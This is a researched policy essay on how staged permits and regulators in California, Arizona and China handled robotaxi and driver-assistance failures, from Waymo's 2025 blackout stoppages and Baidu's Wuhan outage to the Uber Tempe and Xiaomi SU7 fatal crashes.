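On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Waymo had a similar failure in San Francisco a little over three months earlier, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stopped to wait for responses from remote staff, which is cautious behavior for a single car. Baidu's cars may also have stopped as a precaution, but nobody has officially confirmed why.

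### How a power cut stopped Waymo's cars

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. A Waymo treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it can cross and waits at the intersection until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages.

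Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

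Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition, which covers cars that can't proceed without outside help. One car can stop several times, so some news reports were wrong to describe this as more than 1,500 stuck cars. Waymo says the total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

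In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many requests the cars sent, how long the answers took or how long the stops lasted. Waymo also left out stops shorter than two minutes, which can easily block an intersection when the traffic lights are out.

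Still, the public learned more than it did in 2023, when San Francisco had to list the number of unexpected stops as unknown. The commission could ask for a specific figure because it had defined a "stoppage event" in its November 2024 reporting rules.

### Calls that nobody answered

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The true number was probably higher, since emergency and transit workers had more urgent work than filing reports. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension prevented new trips, but hundreds of cars may still have had to get off the streets, many through the same dark intersections.

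A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked Grant Avenue near a fire, although the city had sent the companies two messages to avoid the area. Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

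The hotline was meant to be a backup for when a car got stuck and its normal support failed. But at a city hearing in March, Waymo said the same surge in requests had slowed responses both to its cars and on the hotline, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

Waymo and the city both had evidence six months before the blackout that Waymo's support could fail in an emergency. During another emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the company's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company.

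Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, although software that needed fewer confirmations would also have kept the queue shorter. Tesla (2026) told the commission that its cars completed every ride that day, but those cars had human drivers, so this is little evidence about its software.

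### What is known about Wuhan

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. Some were in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode (2026). Police and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

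The police preliminarily blamed a "system failure" and said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. A traffic police officer said in a video reported by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network trouble, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not published the cause or details of its repairs by early September (FintecDaily, 2026).

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives the more detailed explanation. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their minimal risk strategy required. This fits what customer service told passengers, but neither the police nor Baidu has confirmed it. The explanation also doesn't cover what broke the connection or why so many cars depended on it to keep moving.

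The same commentary puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. These accounts don't contradict the police, since a collision doesn't always injure someone, but they show how dangerous it is to stop on a fast road.

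One passenger's screen displayed a message to stay seated with the belt fastened because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent and got out. Another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (Ifeng, 2026). One person reportedly spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

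The car doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers hesitated to get out, the officer said in the video reported by Reuters. Their hesitation is understandable on an elevated road at night. Staying in the car is good advice when one car has broken down and help is five minutes away, but the same staff can't reach a hundred stopped cars that quickly.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
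| Trouble began | About 5 p.m., December 20, 2025 | First police reports at 8:57 p.m., March 31, 2026 |
| Cars | 829 in the blackout area at some point; number stuck not published | At least 100 stopped, according to a police officer |
| Duration | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more; longest not published | Nearly two hours for one passenger, as reported |
| Cause | Power cut, then a backlog of requests to remote staff | "System failure"; lost cloud connection reported but unconfirmed |
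| Service resumed | Next day, except where power was still out | Partly, after about four months |

### California asks questions and approves more cars

The commission questioned Waymo on January 6, 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference three days later, the company cited trade secrets in declining to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. Waymo disclosed the figures on January 30 but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential. It also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the new rules to address.

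Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not tell city supervisors how many people it had added.

In its May supplement on disruptions, Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and communication with riders. The California Public Utilities Commission found that this answered the request and approved the company's larger territory in August. Staff had asked Waymo to describe its procedures, so the company did not have to demonstrate that they worked.

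Waymo's cars jammed again on July 4, seven weeks after the company filed its supplement and six weeks before the approval. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped transit shuttles, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The jam involved heavy traffic and crowds, so a fix for dark traffic lights might not have prevented it. Mayor Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for major events before they deploy their cars.

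The DMV's April 2026 deadlines for answering emergency crews and directing cars out of closed areas address part of the problem, but a company could meet both and still have a hundred cars that can't move. The commission's September proposal has no rule on mass stoppages either (CPUC).

### China freezes new permits

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on April 1. The next day, a city transport official said the authorities were investigating the cause and would publish their findings. China's ministries called in cities and companies and ordered them to review their operations. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Bloomberg dated the freeze to April and reported that some cities had resumed by July. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported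 on July 23 that authorizations had resumed after several months.

In early August, passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. Some completed trips in the economic development zone, but users in Caidian, another of the districts, waited a long time without getting a car. The service had returned mainly to the suburbs and avoided the busiest central areas. This is a sensible way to restart if Baidu has fixed the fault, but outsiders can't tell whether it has because no cause has been published.

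The freeze also affected companies whose cars had not failed. That was reasonable for a short time, because regulators needed to find out whether other fleets would stop if they lost their connection. The freeze would have been more useful if the authorities had then published what they learned. California, by contrast, published some useful figures but let Waymo expand before anyone had tested its repairs in a comparable emergency.

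China's new national standard for automated driving may prevent a repeat. According to the Ifeng commentary, the version completed in June requires a car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance using its onboard system. The standard becomes binding on July 1, 2027, about eleven months after Apollo Go returned to Wuhan.

### Why a good driving record misses this

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables many things that would normally fail separately. Robotaxis in one fleet share software, a communications network and support staff. They may also share depots, which is why the power cut hit both Waymo's cars and the depots where the company would have parked them.

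Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given evening. If the failures are independent, the company will have to rescue at least one car on slightly more than half of evenings, and it will almost never have to rescue ten on the same evening. Now suppose the cars get stuck only when a server they all depend on fails, which happens one evening in 1,000. Each car gets stuck as often as before, on average, but all 800 stop at once. A regulator who looks only at stops per car or per mile can't tell these fleets apart.

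Test mileage doesn't help much either. California's 50,000 miles per phase can show how a car handles a dark traffic light, but if only a few cars are testing, remote staff will answer each request quickly. Waymo's experience in smaller outages probably had the same weakness. The checks worked because there were too few requests to overwhelm the staff.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis in the December pictures were also blocking other robotaxis. Remote staff might then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem. The head of the San Francisco firefighters' union described lines of Waymo cars in which the first one gets confused and the rest stop behind it.

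Smith wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, when a human driver wouldn't pause, arguably belongs at Level 3. Reclassifying the cars wouldn't clear a blocked street, but a stricter definition would make it harder for a company to count every stop as safe.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said the San Francisco outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A minimum number of remote staff, like the one in China's guidelines, might have helped there, but it would not help cars that have lost their connection, as reportedly happened in Wuhan.

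### Testing a big failure with a few cars

A company can reproduce the San Francisco backlog with a small fleet if it reduces the support staff in proportion. For example, suppose a worker takes one minute to answer a car's request, and the car then drives for five minutes before it needs another answer. Twenty workers can answer 20 requests a minute, which is enough for 120 cars. With 400 cars, each car gets an answer only every 20 minutes. It drives for five minutes and stands still for fifteen, so about 300 cars are stationary at any moment.

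A test of twenty cars would produce much the same queue if only one support worker were on duty, but no queue if the whole support team were.

In March, Waymo told city supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or roughly 43 cars each. Even if it also had 70 in December, and all of them had been working only on the blackout, each would have had about 12 cars. Waymo could have put 12 cars on a closed course with dark traffic lights and had one operator answer their requests. Simulated cars would also work, since the test would mainly measure how many requests one person can handle.

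To test for a lost connection, the company would first cut the link to one car on a closed road and see where it stops. It could then take the positions of its whole fleet at 9 p.m. on an ordinary weekday, assume every car stopped there, and work out which roads would be blocked and how long it would take to clear the cars. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars takes five hours. The company already has the location data, so it could do this second step at a desk in an afternoon.

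San Francisco has similarly asked that companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with city agencies in tabletop and road exercises, and update them when the fleet or territory grows. The city has found that companies cooperate best when they are waiting for a permit decision, so the best time to require an exercise is before an expansion.

The organizers could tell the company that its cars have lost remote help and time how long the company takes to clear the streets. They wouldn't need to predict whether a power cut, a cloud fault or a fireworks show will cause the next stoppage.

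## Cars that fell outside the permits: Uber, Tesla and Xiaomi

Staged permits cover only cars that the law counts as automated, and only where that law applies. Uber avoided California's permit by moving its test cars to Arizona. Tesla needs no autonomous vehicle permit for its ride service in California because the state treats the system it uses as driver assistance. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone company that also makes cars, sold assisted driving to private buyers, who could use it on motorways without Xiaomi going through any of the stages that robotaxi companies go through.

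### Uber refuses a permit

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee at the wheel. Uber had no testing permit. The DMV had learned of the program only two days earlier, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*.

Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving program, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that California's permit law didn't apply to Uber's cars. The state defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a human controlling or monitoring it. Uber's cars needed monitoring at all times, so he considered them no different from a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed no permit. He also asked what threshold a car had to cross to become fully autonomous. "Is it being able to make sharp turns?" he said, according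 to Consumer Watchdog's *Defying California, Uber Won’t Stop Self-Driving Cars*.

That was a fair question, and Uber said the DMV hadn't answered it. But Uber's argument would have defeated the purpose of the law. Companies test prototypes with a driver because every prototype needs monitoring. If needing monitoring exempted a car, a company would need a permit for testing with a driver only once its cars no longer needed the driver.

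On December 16, the state's lawyers threatened to go to court unless Uber took its cars off the road immediately and kept them off until it had a permit, which 20 other companies already had (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*). On December 21, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations and Uber stopped (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). Every car on the road needs a registration, whatever its maker calls it, so the DMV could act without first winning the argument about definitions.

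The next day, Arizona promoted itself as a place to test. Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed the lack of special permit or licensing requirements among the state's attractions. "California may not want you, but we do," Governor Doug Ducey said in a statement quoted by KPBS (2016).

Uber soon decided to apply for the California permit after all, according to Fortune (2017). By March 2018 it was testing in San Francisco again as well as in Arizona.

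### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

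| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
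| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second pause before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, early enough for the car to stop. The software failed because it discarded an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane, but after each reclassification the software had no record of her movement and treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's own test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

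Uber's braking rules then made things worse, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake hard unnecessarily, so it programmed them to wait one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though hard braking might have made a fatal impact survivable.

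The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Within nine months of the crash, Uber and Volvo had worked out how to run both systems together.

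That left the person at the wheel to prevent a crash, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and for five of the last six seconds. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Her distraction was the official probable cause, but Uber had made distraction more likely. In the autumn of 2017 the company went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars with the same staff. A camera filmed the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

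Levandowski had told California that "highly trained vehicle operators" made Uber's cars no different from any other car on the road. The driver in Tempe had completed three weeks of training and driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People find it very hard to keep watching a machine after it has done the same loop correctly dozens of times, which the investigators called automation complacency.

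### What Arizona had required

When Uber arrived in Arizona, the state's only rule about how automated cars operated was that somebody, inside or outside the car, should be able to direct it if necessary. Uber did not have to apply for anything or explain how it would keep its drivers attentive.

Ducey issued a new order 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing empty cars to send the state a written statement that, among other things, the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. The transportation department had no process for checking these statements. Companies with a person on board were exempt, so Uber didn't send one. Arizona had in effect assumed that a driver was enough to protect the public.

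Eight days after the crash, Ducey told the department to suspend Uber's testing. The NTSB named the department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review the application. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania took the lesson more seriously, and in July 2018 guidance it asked companies testing above 25 miles an hour to either put a second person in the front seat or give a single driver enhanced training.

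California's permit might well not have saved Herzberg. It required trained drivers, earlier tests in controlled conditions, and reports of collisions and disengagements. Uber could have met the first two conditions with the program it ran in Tempe, and neither covered the one-second pause or the second seat. The disengagement reports might even have made an inattentive driver look better, since someone watching television takes over less often. The permit would, however, have given the DMV a file on the company and a right to ask questions, which is more than Arizona had.

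### Tesla stays at Level 2

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and follow a route through city streets, but it is a Level 2 system because the driver has to watch the road and correct it. California law excludes driver assistance that can't drive the car without a human's "active control or monitoring", as Tesla pointed out to the Public Utilities Commission in February 2026. This exclusion still covers Tesla's system, though Levandowski failed to secure it for Uber by comparing Uber's cars with Tesla's.

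The two companies' cars may have looked much alike from the sidewalk, but SAE levels depend largely on what the maker designs the car to do. A prototype meant to drive unsupervised one day is Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it, while a finished product that always needs supervision is Level 2, however well it drives. Tesla's position is awkward because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly said that the company is months away from driverless service in California.

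Tesla's system is used far more widely than Waymo's. Tesla told investors in January 2026 that it had about 1.1 million active Full Self-Driving customers, while Waymo's recall that June covered 3,871 driving systems. Yet Waymo has to send California regular reports on its driverless cars, while Tesla doesn't have to file any of the state's safety reports for autonomous vehicles because its system is classed as Level 2, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). The federal government does get some information through NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and NHTSA has escalated an investigation into how Tesla's system handles poor visibility.

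Tesla also carries paying passengers with this system. In July 2025 it opened a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with employees at the wheel, under the type of charter permit that limousine companies hold. Just before the launch, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, the commission said Tesla could not "test or transport the public" in a self-driving vehicle, with or without a driver. In March 2026 a senior commission official confirmed that Tesla still ran no autonomous service in the state, according to Electrek (2026).

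Since 2014, Tesla has held a DMV permit to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, under which it may not charge for rides, according to the DMV's statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. But Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to state records cited in Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026). Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles by the summer of 2025, according to The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025).

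The reports that come with test miles may be what keeps Tesla from driverless testing. Tesla has objected to quarterly reports on Level 2 ride services as "burdensome". The 50,000 test miles required before driverless testing are very unlikely to stop a company of its size.

Tesla can also expand outside California. It has run an autonomous service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. In August 2026 Nevada's transportation authority approved up to 5,000 fully autonomous Teslas in the Las Vegas area for the first year of Tesla's permit, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Nevada does set conditions, including an approved operational design domain, so its rules are much stricter than Arizona's were in 2016. But Tesla, which has no recent autonomous test miles in California, got a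 limit five times as high as the 1,000 vehicles allowed for Waymo, the company with the most experience.

### The advertising case

California has been more willing to police what Tesla says about its system. Tesla had advertised the system as designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023 the DMV accused Tesla of false advertising in filings against its manufacturer and dealer licenses, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. Tesla then dropped the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" and added the word "Supervised". A judge heard the case in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November. Tesla made further changes and kept its licenses.

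For years, Tesla told regulators that a human had to supervise the car but told buyers nearly the opposite in its advertising. The DMV was right to object, because buyers who believe the advertising supervise the car less well. But the case could only change how Tesla described the software, which kept driving the same cars under a new name.

Waymo, a competitor with an obvious interest, wants the commission to bar Level 2 ride services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi", and to make them get each rider's consent before the trip. Tesla replied that existing law already prohibits misleading advertising. The DMV's case supports that point, though it took more than two years.

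Tesla argued that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for deciding when to switch the system on, and that the decision shouldn't depend on the passenger's consent. It accepted that passengers should get advance notice, and was open to rules on driver training provided the commission kept them separate from its rules for autonomous vehicles.

Tesla says that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with the system on. That figure is for a human and a computer driving together, so it doesn't show how safely the computer would drive alone. Drivers may also use the system mostly on easier roads. Regular reports of miles and crashes by type of road would let the state check the claim, and Tesla would benefit considerably from them if the claim is right.

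### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, in eastern China, and caught fire. Three university students died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic to the other side. Three days after the crash, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
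| 10:27:17 p.m. | Navigation-assisted driving comes on, at 116 km/h |
| 10:28:17 | The car warns the driver about distraction |
| 10:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 10:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left and braking |
| 10:44:26 to 10:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last known speed is about 97 km/h |

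The driver had between two and four seconds from the first warning. At 116 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 32 meters a second and takes around 65 meters to stop under hard braking. A driver who needed one second to react would therefore have needed about 97 meters to stop, a distance the car covers in about three seconds at that speed. A Level 3 system would have had to give more notice, but Level 2 systems have no such requirement because the driver is supposed to have seen the roadworks already.

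The timeline is Xiaomi's own account, and the Cruise case is a reason to treat company accounts with care. But this one reflects badly on the car, because it shows that the assistance system recognized the closure very late. Xiaomi also said that the backup, emergency braking, was not built to respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals.

### China tightens the rules on assistance

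In April 2025 China's industry ministry called in the carmakers and told them to test assisted driving thoroughly, state its limits clearly and stop exaggerating what it could do. Some rules had already tightened in February, a month before the crash, when a notice required companies to register software updates with the ministry before sending them out. This matters particularly for assisted driving because an update can give a car new abilities overnight, leaving its owner to test them on the road.

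In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s. The market regulator said their motorway assistance might fail to recognize, warn of or handle some extreme situations. Chinese law still held the driver responsible for watching the road, but the regulator treated the system's weakness as a defect.

The mandatory standard took longer. A standards committee published the first draft on September 17, 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The ministry announced the final version, GB 47955-2026, on July 2, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, 21 months after the crash. In the meantime, 70% of new passenger cars came with combined driver assistance, and more than 30% could follow a navigation route, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026).

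The standard covers basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems, and navigation-assisted driving. It sets requirements for what the systems do, what data they record, how they communicate with the driver, and how the maker instructs and trains users, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). An April draft would also have temporarily locked drivers out of the system if they repeatedly took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, according to Machine Herald (2026).

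China approves vehicles before sale, so inspectors can apply the driver-assistance standard at that stage. A second standard, on automatic emergency braking, follows in January 2028, according to News18a's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026). Neither Uber's test car nor the SU7 had a backup that would brake for what was in front of it, so the braking standard may matter as much as the one on assistance.

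### Where to draw the line

There is a good case for lighter rules when a human supervises. The driver can correct many of the software's mistakes, and can move the car if it gets stuck in front of a fire engine. Simple driver-assistance features also prevent crashes. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was the feature most likely to have saved Herzberg. If California demanded 50,000 test miles and a safety case for each of these features, carmakers would add them more slowly and more people would die.

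The case weakens as the system improves. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month with a system that needs correcting every ten miles has to step in a hundred times a month and will stay alert. If the system needs correcting every 10,000 miles, the driver may wait ten months for the first serious mistake and will probably have stopped watching by then. Uber couldn't keep paid, trained employees attentive even with a camera pointed at them. Private owners have less training and don't risk losing a job if they look at a phone.

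A boundary based on the maker's description is easy to apply, and companies know in advance which rules they face. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A carmaker that takes responsibility for the driving at Level 3 needs a permit in California, while one that leaves responsibility with the customer can sell a system that works on far more roads. Mercedes moved toward the second approach in 2026, though mostly because of cost and weak demand.

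A boundary based on what the car does needs an answer to Levandowski's question. Regulators could measure how long ordinary drivers go without having to correct the system, but companies could manipulate that number, as they could with disengagements. Listing the tasks, such as turning at junctions and obeying traffic lights without the driver's input, would be more practical. A system that does all of them in a city should count as more than lane keeping, whatever its maker calls it. The DMV's April 2026 rules already allow the agency to consider more than the maker's label.

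The number of users should count as well. If a fault appears once in ten million miles, a hundred test cars each driving 100 miles a day would meet it about once in three years. A million private cars each using the system for ten miles a day would meet it about once a day. Most of those drivers would catch it, but a few wouldn't. Under a rule based only on the level of automation, the state has no reason to ask how many people will use the system.

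A state could do all of this without putting Level 2 cars through the robotaxi permits. It could leave the cars free to drive and require more of the maker as the number of users grows, starting with reports of miles and crashes, then checks on how well the car monitors its driver, then notice of major software updates. China's new standard is simpler because it applies to every maker regardless of size. Neither approach would do much about companies that move to another state, as Uber did, unless it is national. For that reason, the NTSB also asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and to evaluate the assessments.

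California's commission is considering Level 2 ride services in its current rulemaking, so it could require Tesla to report miles and crashes for its hired cars without waiting for Congress. But it has no power over private owners, who do most of the driving with Level 2 systems.

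## Which stages found problems early and which delayed scrutiny

Most of the known problems came to light after the cars were in full public service. Below, a problem counts as found early if exposure was still small and the regulator quickly heard of it and acted. Scrutiny counts as delayed if a known warning or test went unused until exposure was large. Two of the exposure figures used are the size of Baidu's Wuhan fleet, around 1,000 cars according to Smy in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, and the size of Waymo's school-bus recall, more than 3,000 cars according to the industry group NetChoice.

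| Problem | Stage at discovery | Exposure | Who noticed | Time to regulatory action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's pedestrian detection, 2018 | Testing with a driver | Fleet size unknown; one route driven about 50,000 times | Unknown before the fatal crash | 8 days to suspension | Delayed |
| Cars blocking San Francisco fire crews, 2022–23 | Limited paid service and free rides | 30 cars in paid service at first; total unknown | 911 callers, firefighters | Almost 15 months to a fleet cut | Found early, acted on late |
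| Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, 2023 | Full service | 950 driving systems | Cruise staff, then city officials | 22 days to suspension | Delayed |
| Waymo passing school buses, 2025 | Full service | Over 3,000 cars | Atlanta video, Austin school district | About a month to a federal investigation | Delayed |
| Waymo's blackout stoppages, 2025 | Full service | 829 cars in the area | Dispatchers, transit staff | 17 days to written questions; no restriction | Delayed |
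| Waymo in freeway construction zones, 2026 | Public freeway rides | 3,871 driving systems | Unknown | Almost 6 months from the first California incident to the DMV's order | Delayed |
| Waymo on flooded roads, 2026 | Full service | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Baidu's Wuhan stoppage, 2026 | Full service | About 1,000 cars | People who called the police | Permit freeze within weeks | Delayed, if a lost connection was the cause |
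| Zoox in heavy smoke, 2026 | Free demonstration rides | About 105 cars | Unknown | Unknown | Early, judging by exposure alone |
| Xiaomi's late warning of roadworks, 2025 | None | 116,887 cars | Unknown before the fatal crash | Weeks to a ministry warning; about 6 months to a recall | No stage to find it |
| Tesla's assistance in poor visibility | None | About 1.1 million customers | Unknown | Unknown | No stage to find it |
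| Faults in German trials | Mostly testing with a driver | About 250 vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Little learned in public |
| Faults in Beijing's driverless taxis | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

American regulators were quickest to restrict a company after a car had seriously hurt somebody. Arizona took 8 days and California took 22, although Cruise had withheld the video. Regulators took far longer to act on the blocked fire crews and the construction zones, and the early incidents in both cases injured no one. The six-month figure for the construction zones may overstate the DMV's delay, because the "prior restrictions" of May that it mentioned in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) may have been its own. Still, this is roughly the reverse of how a staged system is supposed to work, which is to let regulators act on warnings before serious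 harm occurs.

Outsiders also noticed many of the problems the permit system missed. Firefighters, dispatchers and a school district had records that the permit agencies had never asked for.

The table understates how many faults the early stages caught, because it includes only faults that got through testing. When a safety driver catches a fault and an engineer fixes it, nobody outside the company hears about it. Years of testing may have removed thousands of faults this way.

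There are also too few cases to rank the four systems. Waymo accounts for four rows, partly because it has by far the largest American robotaxi fleet and partly because American agencies publish recalls and crash reports. Beijing's row is blank because the city doesn't publish its incidents. Counts from a fleet of thirty cars and from a million private owners aren't comparable either. The verdicts on individual problems are more reliable than any comparison between countries, though they also involve judgment and some hindsight.

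### How much a clean record proves

California lets a company move on after 50,000 test miles in each phase. Suppose a company drives all of them without an injury crash. If such crashes happen independently at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an injury crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n.

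If a system drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, 3/n gives an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers had 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, in the four urban areas where Waymo then ran driverless cars. The clean record therefore rules out only systems that crash at more than about 40 times the human rate. A system with ten times the human rate would have a 47% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

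*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND analysis by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many failure-free miles a company would need to show that its cars match human drivers. The table combines those figures with two later benchmarks, one from Teoh and colleagues and the other from Waymo's safety data page.

| Human benchmark | Rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Waymo's adjusted figure | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
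| Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Reported injuries, Kalra and Paddock | 0.77 | 3.9 million |
| Deaths, Kalra and Paddock | 0.0109 | 275 million |

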